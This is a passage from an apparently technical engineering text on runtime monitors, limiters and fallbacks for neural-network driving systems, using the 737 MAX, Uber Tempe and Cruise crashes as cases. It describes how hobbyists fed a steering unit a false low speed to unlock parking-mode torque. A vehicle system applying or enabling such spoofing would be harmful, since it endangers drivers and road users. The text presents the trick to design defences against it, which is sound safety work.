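An engineer can reverse the calculation and derive a limit from the driver's reaction time. If the driver starts to correct after t seconds, the highest constant acceleration a that keeps the car in its lane satisfies ½at² + (at)²/(2 × 3) = 0.85. For a reaction time of 1 second, a is 1.2 metres per second squared, which still lets the car follow bends with a radius of 750 metres at 30 metres per second. For 1.5 seconds, a is only 0.63, which is too low for the 1,000-metre bend, where the car needs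 0.9. A fixed limit that protects drivers who react slowly therefore makes the network much less useful. Checks that take the lane's position into account can be stricter where the road is straight.

Reaction times also have to be measured during the kind of driving in question. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a suitable method. Experimenters fitted a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype system that simulated hands-free steering, and studied how drivers handled steering failures on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. Additional safety equipment let the experimenters keep control of the car.

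The driver's effort matters as well as the time. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* lists problems drawn from research by ANCAP, Australasia's car-safety programme. Two of them, the force needed to override the steering and the sideways speed left after a correction, also apply to a limiter. In the case with a steady build-up and a 0.7-second reaction time, the car is drifting at 1.2 metres per second when the driver takes over, and cutting the torque to zero at that moment does not stop the drift.

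### How a false speed signal defeats a limit

Many cars can park themselves, which takes a lot of steering torque because the tyres resist turning when the car is almost stationary. The steering unit allows this torque only at low speed. Some hobbyists wanted stronger steering than the lane-keeping messages allow, so they put the unit in its parking mode and sent it a false speed of 5 miles per hour while the car was moving much faster.

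Engineers at comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip and thought the car was going to flip. In this mode the motor can turn the wheel faster than an attentive driver can respond, and with more force than the driver can resist. The steering unit was working as designed, because it applied the correct limit for the speed it had received.

An angle limit based on the same false speed would fail in the same way, making the speed signal a common cause of failure for both limits. At 5 miles per hour, or 2.2 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared corresponds to a turning radius of 1.7 metres. No ordinary car can turn that tightly, so the limiter would accept any angle. A second limiter outside the steering unit may not solve the problem either if it relies on the car's ordinary steering-angle sensor, because carmakers did not design that sensor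 for safety-critical control.

For the motorway network, the list of permitted messages should leave out parking commands and anything that reports the car's speed. Like the monitor, the limiter should compare two sources for the speed, and the network's computer must not be able to write to either. If they disagree, the limiter should use the higher speed, since that gives the stricter steering limit, and warn the driver. If a car offers both motorway steering and automatic parking, parking mode must be available only when the wheel sensors show that the car is nearly stationary.

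### How permitted commands added up in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a limit applies to each command but not to their total. A flight software function called MCAS, which had no learned component, contributed to both. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. But if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS activated again, with no limit on the number of activations.

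On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. All 189 people on board died. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

If the pilots undo 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree movement, five activations leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one uncorrected activation, even though each movement stayed within its limit. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had relied on incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reached a similar conclusion in 2019, and added that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect the pilots. During development, Boeing had raised the limit for one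 activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which made its assumptions about the crew more important.

The redesigned software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares the readings of two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high. Pilots can always counteract it with the control column alone.

A car can go wrong in the same way. If the motorway network pulls to the right, the driver corrects it, and the network pulls again as soon as the driver lets go, each pull may be within the limits for torque and rate, so the limiter should keep counting across interruptions. It could, for example, withdraw permission if the driver has to resist the steering in the same direction twice within 30 seconds, and restore it only when the driver engages the system again. The same applies to ISO's 5-metre-per-second allowance for braking, because if the count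 restarts after every short pause, four bursts of braking can slow the car by 20 metres per second.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A limiter can block a command but can't supply a missing one. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 50 metres behind a lorry that is doing 20, and the network doesn't detect the lorry and requests a constant speed. That request is on the list of permitted messages, within range, unchanged from the last one and up to date, and the driver has engaged the system. The limiter lets it through, and the car hits the lorry five seconds later.

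*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* accepts this gap. It argues that in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option", and that drivers must never rely on the car to take an action. In this example, an attentive driver who can brake at 6 metres per second squared has 4.2 seconds to start braking, which should be enough, but not for a driver whose attention takes ten seconds to return to the road, as in some of the studies that NHTSA cited.

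The same applies when the panda stops transmitting in the 1,000-metre bend, where the driver has about 1.4 seconds before the car reaches the line. This is usually acceptable if the driver has just pressed the brake and is therefore alert, but after a software crash the driver may not be paying attention.

openpilot therefore needs to know whether the driver is attentive, and it finds out with a camera and a second neural network, which runs on the main device. This weakens the claim that functional safety does not depend on a network. It holds for the limits on steering and acceleration, which the panda enforces whatever the driver is doing. But those limits are safe only if someone is ready to respond, and a learned component makes that judgement. *Safety* forbids publishers of modified versions to disable or weaken the driver monitoring, so comma.ai evidently regards it as necessary.

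An engineer who adopts this design should include the driver monitoring in the hazard analysis. If the monitoring classifies a sleeping driver as attentive, the car will hit the lorry even though the limiter works as designed. A car that drives without supervision can't use silence as its safe state.

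## Checking commands against the surroundings

A request to hold 30 metres per second passes the limiter whether the motorway is empty or a lorry has stopped in the lane. A monitor that has the lorry's position can distinguish these cases, but it also needs a rule for when to reject a command. If it waits until a crash is certain, the fallback can no longer prevent the crash, but if it rejects every command that brings the car closer to something, the car can't drive in traffic.

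### The recoverability condition

The monitor must permit a command only if it would leave the car in a recoverable state at the next check. A state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the car to safety from there without hitting anything or leaving the lane. Sha's rule for the Simplex architecture also tests a command by the state it would lead to.

On the motorway, a fallback that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks. When the stopped lorry is 100 metres ahead, holding speed would leave a gap of 97 metres at the next check, so the monitor permits it. At 92 metres, holding speed would leave only 89, so the monitor rejects it while the fallback still has 92 metres in which to stop. A monitor that checked only the current gap,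 as the pendulum's did, would permit holding speed at 92 metres, and by the next check the gap would be a metre too short for the fallback to stop the car.

If every permitted command leads to a recoverable state, and the fallback never leaves the recoverable states, then a car that starts in one always stays in one. But if the driver switches the network on at 30 metres per second with the lorry 60 metres ahead, the car starts in an unrecoverable state and the monitor can't make it safe, so the trusted side should not engage the network.

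The prediction also has to allow for measurement errors. If the true speed could be 0.5 metres per second higher than measured and the true gap 1 metre shorter, the fallback needs about 94 metres instead of 90.

An engineer can calculate the recoverable states in advance, as Nesti and colleagues did with their ellipsoid, but this becomes difficult with many moving objects. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an alternative, in which the computer simulates the fallback during operation and keeps the latest safe trajectory. For a network that outputs a path, the trusted side could take the first 0.1 seconds of each new path, add a braking manoeuvre and check the result for collisions. If there are none, the car follows the path for those 0.1 seconds and the trusted side stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car performs the braking manoeuvre stored at the previous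 check.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Aviation adopted the Simplex idea earlier and more formally than the car industry. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea from work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 to a 2001 article by Sha, who described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". A 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it run-time assurance. A 2015 study considered several fallbacks instead of one and extended the idea from flight control to guidance and mission planning.

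The standards body ASTM published its first standard on the method in 2017 and revised it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is meant mainly for unmanned aircraft and covers any function that engineers have not developed to normal aviation rules, including machine learning. Its main example is a ground collision avoidance system like the one on the US Air Force's F-16s, with the pilot as the unassured function. The pilot flies until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, rolls the aircraft and pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

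ASTM defines two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means the safety system has failed. The monitor switches to the fallback at the inner one. The designer has to place the inner boundary far enough inside the outer one to leave time for the whole recovery, from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. In the lorry example, the outer boundary is the back of the lorry, and the inner one is about 94 metres away, plus the distance the car covers before the next check.

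The standard also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which both a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. In fog, a radar monitor may detect a stopped lorry, but a fallback that finds the lane with lidar may be unable to steer. Fog is then outside the coverage, and the network must not drive in it, however well it performs there. This rule is stricter than the ones many driver-assistance systems follow, and it would be worth copying in cars.

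### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike mountains, other drivers can change speed and direction. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't be guaranteed to avoid a crash, because the cars around it could all steer into it at once. Recoverability in traffic therefore depends on assumptions about what other drivers might do.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned such assumptions into driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They aimed for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Under the rules, the car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

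The first rule becomes a formula for the minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate it is sure to achieve. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, a the highest acceleration during the response time, b the braking of the car behind and c the hardest braking of the car ahead. The first three terms are the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

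If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 = 95.3 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.3, so the minimum gap is about 39 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a lorry moving at 20 metres per second, the minimum rises to 70 metres. The car in the limiter's example, 50 metres behind such a lorry, was therefore already too close. A monitor designed on the assumption that the lorry would hold its speed could have intervened as late as a gap of about 13 metres.

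When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses the same step-by-step argument as the recoverability condition. A monitor can also apply the rule to each vehicle separately and use the strictest resulting limit on acceleration, which keeps the calculation short in heavy traffic.

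The proof holds only if the cars' braking stays within the assumed limits. Lowering c, the assumed maximum braking rate of the car ahead, from 8 to 6 metres per second squared shrinks the minimum gap between two cars at 30 metres per second from 39 metres to 20. If the car ahead then brakes at 8, the car behind hits it while going about 10 metres per second faster. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly would require a gap of 95 metres, which other drivers would constantly pull into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

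The engineering association IEEE has made some progress on standardising the assumptions. Its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, covers which behaviours of other road users a safety model has to consider, and IEEE approved an amendment to it in 2025. A separate guide covers how to choose values for the assumptions, though IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* cautions that following the guide does not guarantee a safe system. The mathematics is more settled. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS rules for distance along the road do not collide.

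All of this assumes that the monitor has the positions of the other vehicles. If it takes them from the motorway network and the network has missed the lorry, the monitor cannot apply the formula to it.

### A lidar detector with a guarantee

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews fatal crashes and finds that missed obstacles are a common factor. (Lead author Ayoosh Bansal is not the Bansal of *ChauffeurNet*.) In three of the four crashes with a published investigation report, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The researchers therefore built a monitor that only checks whether something is in the way.

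Checking commands against the surroundings is much easier than full perception. The monitor doesn't need to identify an object to keep the car from hitting it, and the object's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. Distance matters more. Underestimating it causes early braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the monitor needs a firm limit on overestimates.

The monitor uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with no learned parts. A rotating lidar has a column of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. For each direction the lidar faces, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the ground, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one line to the next, the algorithm classifies the upper point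 as part of an obstacle.

The algorithm is simple enough to analyse with geometry. When two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, the line between the points they hit has a slope of 90 degrees. The line from the last ground point to the first obstacle point has a smaller slope, α. The slope changes by α and then by 90 − α, so at least one of the changes must be 45 degrees or more. That is far above the threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle.

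The beams spread out with distance, so a more distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The exact minimum height rises and falls as individual beams reach or miss the obstacle, and the researchers drew a straight line above all the values. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The same group first derived the model in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), and *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts it to air taxis.

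### The speed limit that follows

The guarantee gives a distance at which the monitor will have detected an obstacle, and the car has to be able to stop within it. With a delay L and braking a, a car at speed v needs vL + v²/(2a) metres. Setting this equal to the available distance D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For example, with the invented constants k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, an obstacle 0.6 metres high is guaranteed to be visible at (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.01 = 50 metres. If the delay is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, aL is 3 and the highest safe speed is √(9 + 600) − 3, or about 21.7 metres per second (78 km/h). The table shows how much this limit depends on the smallest obstacle the car has to avoid.

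| Obstacle height | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 20 m | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 0.6 m | 50 m | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 1.0 m | 90 m | 30.0 m/s (108 km/h) |

Someone therefore has to decide the smallest obstacle the car must stop for. If it is a 0.3-metre piece of debris, the car can't use this lidar at motorway speed. Range also limits speed. The sensor in the researchers' road data reaches 75 metres, which caps the speed at 27.1 metres per second (98 km/h) even when the obstacle is a tall lorry.

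Bad weather lowers the limit further. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth of its clear-weather value and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the range falls to 7.5 metres and the highest safe speed is about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). In dense fog, the car shouldn't be moving at all. The trusted side needs a reliable way to measure visibility, because the guarantee doesn't hold if it uses the clear-weather range in fog.

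For their simulation, the researchers calculated a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h) for avoiding a stationary car, assuming a delay of only 0.01 seconds. However, they measured lidar detection alone taking up to 0.038 seconds, and a real car also has to wait for the next scan and for brake pressure to build up. With the same detection distance and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit would be about 14.4 metres per second (52 km/h).

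### How far the guarantee reaches

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 7,402 adequately detected and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a genuine miss. In 153 cases they judged the label to be wrong, usually because the box drawn around the object was too big, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two pieces.

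They also ran about 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. When the main software missed the vehicle, the monitor did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first moment, as long as the speed was below the calculated limit. Above that limit, it had more collisions than the ideal car.

Both results fit the theory, but they come from conditions where it should hold. The road scenes had clear weather. Many labels show the same vehicle in successive scans, so there were far fewer than 7,565 separate tests. The geometry, which anyone can check, is stronger evidence.

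The geometric proof also depends on several conditions. The lidar beams must return, which they may not do from very dark, mirror-like or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in the road data. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so anything closer than 6.7 metres needs another sensor. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and a mistake in those steps could remove a real obstacle. An engineer who wants to rely on the guarantee should either use the output of the separation step directly and accept more false alarms, or verify the later steps too.

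The collision guarantee applies to stationary obstacles and to those moving away from the car. It covers a lorry ahead on a motorway, but not a car coming the wrong way or a pedestrian stepping out from the side.

A less obvious gap is that Perception Simplex brakes only if its own list of obstacles includes one that could be in the car's path and is missing from the main software's list. If the main software has detected the obstacle, the monitor does nothing, even if the car is about to hit it. The researchers give the example that hitting a deer on the road may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and they did not want a simple monitor to make that choice.

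This rule is not enough for the motorway network. An end-to-end model may detect the lorry and still plan a path into it, and it may not produce a list of obstacles. The engineer can keep the lidar detector and its guarantee but replace the list comparison with the recoverability condition. The monitor then brakes for any obstacle in the path unless the planned path leaves enough room to stop.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

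A monitor that can only brake is inadequate for motorway driving, and some manufacturers want a second system that can also plan. NVIDIA sells driving software called DRIVE AV that has two complete stacks, each a chain of software from perception to planning. One is an end-to-end model called Alpamayo, which takes in camera images and can reason about a scene in words. The other is a classical stack that NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. The first car to use DRIVE AV is the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, which the driver still has to supervise.

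In a design like this, each stack produces a candidate path and an arbitration layer selects which one the car follows. NVIDIA's product page describes the purpose of the two stacks but not how the software selects between them, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds only that "independent safety checks" accompany Alpamayo. The selection method matters most for isolation, because a layer that scores paths for comfort and progress as well as safety could select a smooth path into the lorry over a rough one that stops behind it.

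The recoverability condition would give a clearer rule. Suppose the classical stack detects an object 120 metres ahead and commands braking, but Alpamayo's path continues at 30 metres per second. The arbitration layer doesn't have to switch to the classical stack immediately. The car needs 90 metres to stop and travels 3 metres between checks, so Alpamayo can keep driving for another 27 metres, or 0.9 seconds. By then the object may have turned out to be a bridge, or Alpamayo may have begun to brake. If neither has happened, the classical stack takes over.

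NVIDIA reports that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified its development processes and that third parties assessed parts of its safety system, but it doesn't give the results on these pages. NVIDIA owns the laboratory that inspects how partners build the system into their cars. The company also says its emergency braking and evasive steering meet the 2026 five-star criteria of NCAP, the car-safety rating programme. These are useful checks on the process and on individual functions, but none measures how often the arbitration layer would let a dangerous path through.

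An assessor should therefore ask NVIDIA, or any supplier of such a design, for a test that feeds in dangerous paths and counts how many the vehicle follows. The assessor also needs to know whether the stacks share cameras, a processor or training data, and whether the arbitration layer is verified to the level the hazard requires.

### Checking the world or the network's confidence

All the monitors so far check something outside the network. Another type estimates the network's uncertainty and triggers the fallback when it is high. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If five networks output nearly the same torque command, the system treats the result as reliable, and if they disagree, it treats the scene as unfamiliar.

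This type needs no extra sensors, but the networks can agree and still be wrong. Trained on the same data, all five may misclassify the half-erased line as the lane edge and output almost the same wrong torque. Their outputs may also differ because of a strange shadow on an empty road, where any of them would be safe. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm guarantee.

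| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car's current state | Drift towards the line, whatever the cause | A command that makes recovery impossible before the next check |
| The planned path or command | A dangerous path before the car follows it | Obstacles that the monitor's own sensors miss |
| The network's list of obstacles | Obstacles that the network has missed | A bad decision about an obstacle it has found |
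| The network's uncertainty | Unfamiliar scenes | Errors that the network makes confidently |

ASTM lets the designer combine several monitors, as long as a fixed rule settles conflicts between them. For the motorway network, the main monitor should check the planned path against an independent view of the road. The network's uncertainty can still be useful as an early warning, for instance to lower the speed or alert the driver, but it should only make the system more cautious. High confidence should not override a failed lidar check, because the network's own output would then determine whether its commands are accepted.

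### Missed hazards and unnecessary interventions

A more sensitive monitor lets through fewer dangerous commands but also intervenes more often when it doesn't need to. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate for these false alarms in the system's specification and choose the switching threshold to match.

The false alarm rate has to be very low because dangerous commands are rare and checks are frequent. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 produces a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours. If the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the driver experiences 360 unnecessary interventions for each justified one.

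Requiring two detections in a row before braking works well against false alarms from random noise, but not against an echo from a bridge, which appears in every scan. Waiting for the second detection also adds 0.1 seconds to the delay, which lowers the highest safe speed in the 0.6-metre example from 21.7 to 21.2 metres per second. This small reduction is acceptable if most of the false alarms are random.

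Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* gives the monitor the lane lines the network detects. The monitor then brakes for obstacles the network missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

This breaks the usual rule that a monitor must not rely on the component it checks. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the lane detection and the obstacle detection do not depend on each other. If only the obstacle detection fails, the monitor still has correct lane lines and the guarantee holds. If the lane detection fails, the car is in danger anyway, because it may leave its lane.

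The main concern is that lane detection and obstacle detection could fail together. Suppose that wrong lane lines alone cause a crash 10 per cent of the time, that a missed obstacle causes one 50 per cent of the time without a monitor, and that wrong lane lines make the monitor ignore the obstacle half the time. When both fail, the researchers' formulas then give a crash probability of 55 per cent without a monitor, 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and 32.5 per cent with the new design.

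The researchers accept this because their guarantee never covered double failures. But in an end-to-end model, the two outputs usually come from the same images and share many layers, so double failures may be much more common than in separate systems. For the motorway network, it is safer to give the monitor lane lines from lidar or a map. If the monitor has to use the network's lane lines, it should still brake for any obstacle directly ahead of the car, whichever lane the network places the obstacle in.

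## Designing what happens when the component is overridden

When the monitor rejects the network's path on a motorway, the car is still travelling at 30 metres per second and something else has to steer it. The trusted side can hand control to the driver, slow down, stop in the lane, pull over or continue with a second driving system. Each response depends on parts of the car that may have failed along with the network, and each is dangerous in some places.

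### Five ways to continue without the network

The table gives example figures for a car that starts at 30 metres per second in the middle of three lanes.

| Response | What must still work | Time and distance | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | Warning, manual steering and brakes, an attentive driver | 3 s and 90 m, or 10 s and 300 m if the driver is distracted | In bends, or close behind another vehicle |
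| Slow to 20 m/s | Lane position, steering, brakes | 5 s and 125 m at 2 m/s² | In fast, dense traffic |
| Stop in lane | Lane position or a stored path, steering, brakes | 10 s and 150 m at 3 m/s² | On motorways, in tunnels, on railway crossings |
| Pull over | All of the above, plus a view to the side and rear and the position of the hard shoulder | About 20 s and 450 m | Across busy lanes, or after a collision |
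| Second system | Its own sensors, computer and path to the actuators | Minutes | In conditions the second system can't handle |

All five also need electrical power for as long as they last. If the trusted side and the steering motor draw 500 watts on average, a 20-second pull-over uses about 3 watt-hours, which a small reserve battery can supply, while another half hour of driving uses 250 watt-hours.

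Handing control to the driver takes time, so the fallback has to keep steering until the driver has taken over. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two kinds of handover in Uber's 2018 test cars. When a car was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an alert. If the operator didn't respond, it sounded another and began to slow down. After a sudden fault, the alert came only when the system switched off. On one trip, an operator took control 3 seconds after an alert. By then, a car without steering torque in the 1,000-metre bend would already have crossed the line.

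A car that stops in its lane has to stay in that lane for the whole stopping distance. If the lane sensors have failed, the trusted side can follow the last path it accepted, using the wheel speeds and yaw rate. Suppose the car's heading is wrong by half a degree. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 75 metres and 0.65 metres to one side, still in its lane. At 3 metres per second squared, it stops after 150 metres and 1.3 metres to the side, over the line. A car whose lane sensors have failed should therefore brake harder, even though this gives the drivers behind less time to react.

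If a second system takes over the driving, the car doesn't have to stop in fast traffic, but it then has no further backup. If the second system fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 1.8 million during a 20-second pull-over and 1 in 20,000 during another 30 minutes of driving. The second system should normally drive only as far as the next safe place to stop.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, chose how a car responded to a fault according to what still worked. Cruise (2024) published the scheme with an investigation of one of its crashes. If the fault was harmless, the car finished its shift. If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to base. If a fault put its ability to drive at risk, the car pulled over. After a partial loss of the main driving system, a secondary system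 slowed the car gradually and steered it out of places such as junctions. After a total loss, the car stopped quickly in its lane. This order is sensible for faults inside the car, but it doesn't account for what has happened outside.

### Giving control back to the network

As with the pendulum, the condition for returning control must be stricter than the condition for removing it. Suppose the fallback takes over when the car is 0.4 metres from the line. Before returning control, the trusted side could require the car to be at least 0.75 metres from both lines and drifting at less than 0.1 metres per second. It could also let the network keep proposing paths while the fallback drives, and return control only after 5 seconds in which every proposal passes the monitor's check. Removal must never have such a waiting time, because the fallback may need every tenth of a second.

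Strict conditions for returning control to the network slow the switching but don't end it. If the network goes wrong again as soon as it regains control, the car drifts from 0.75 to 0.4 metres from the line in about 0.7 seconds at the earlier drift rate of 0.52 metres per second. If the fallback then needs 5 seconds to centre the car and 5 more to check the proposals, the cycle repeats more than five times a minute. As with the repeated activations in the 737 MAX, the trusted side has to count the overrides. It could, for example, lock the network out for the rest of the trip after a second override within ten minutes. Cruise's scheme "latched" failures, so they stayed in force even if the symptom disappeared. A car with anything worse than a harmless fault received no new trips until staff repaired it.

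A person should also confirm the return of control, so that the driver knows who is steering. It is worth making the system harder to engage than to disengage, as in Uber's test cars. The operator had to pull up a red knob and then press a separate button to engage the system, but could disengage it at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing the knob down. However, the operator who took over after 3 seconds switched the system back on 10 seconds later. Pressing a button doesn't show that the problem has gone away, so the trusted side still has to apply its own conditions.

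### Tempe: a protection that separation removed

That operator's trip ended in a fatal crash 19 minutes later. On 18 March 2018, her car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection from the car.

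The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Switching off Volvo's systems prevented interference, but Uber's own emergency braking did not replace all of their functions.

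Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It then reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

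After the delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the delay alone would have had limited benefit. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system recognised the emergency. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it built up, or jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took more than a second to develop. If the system had started to brake immediately within those limits, the impact speed would have been roughly 50 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been roughly 35 km/h. An engineer who limits jerk to protect the driver from a faulty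 network should therefore exempt the fallback's emergency braking.

Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

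Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule, so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so the result is weak evidence about motorway speeds.

An engineer who separates two systems should list every function that the separation disables and show what replaces it. For braking, a simple priority rule is to obey the stronger of two valid requests. False alarms add up under this rule, so if one system brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours and the other twice, the driver experiences up to three unnecessary brakings in that time. Steering needs a different rule because two requests can point in opposite directions.

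### San Francisco: a fallback with the wrong picture

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping for good.

The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether to stay where it was or pull over, based partly on where the impact had occurred. The lidars could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg because the car's body hid the rest of her. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car would probably have stayed still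 if the software had been right about either the impact or the lane.

Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it. A monitor that checks only for such faults would not have been triggered. The pull-over also relied on the object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so the driving system and its fallback failed from a common cause.

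Wheel sensors eventually triggered the stop. A front wheel spun 3.8 seconds after the impact because the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement. Two seconds later, the car entered a degraded state because its wheels were rotating at different rates, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. The software treated the wheel slip as a problem with the car, not as a sign that someone was underneath. A trusted side that stopped the car for any unexplained wheel slip after a collision could have acted about two seconds sooner.

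A fallback aims for a state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

After a collision, the car should stay still by default. It should move only if there is positive evidence, from a source other than the tracking that preceded the impact, that nobody is under or beside it, or if a person who can see the scene approves. The engineer should define exceptions in advance, such as a car that has stopped on a railway crossing. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA, stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

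### When a whole fleet stops

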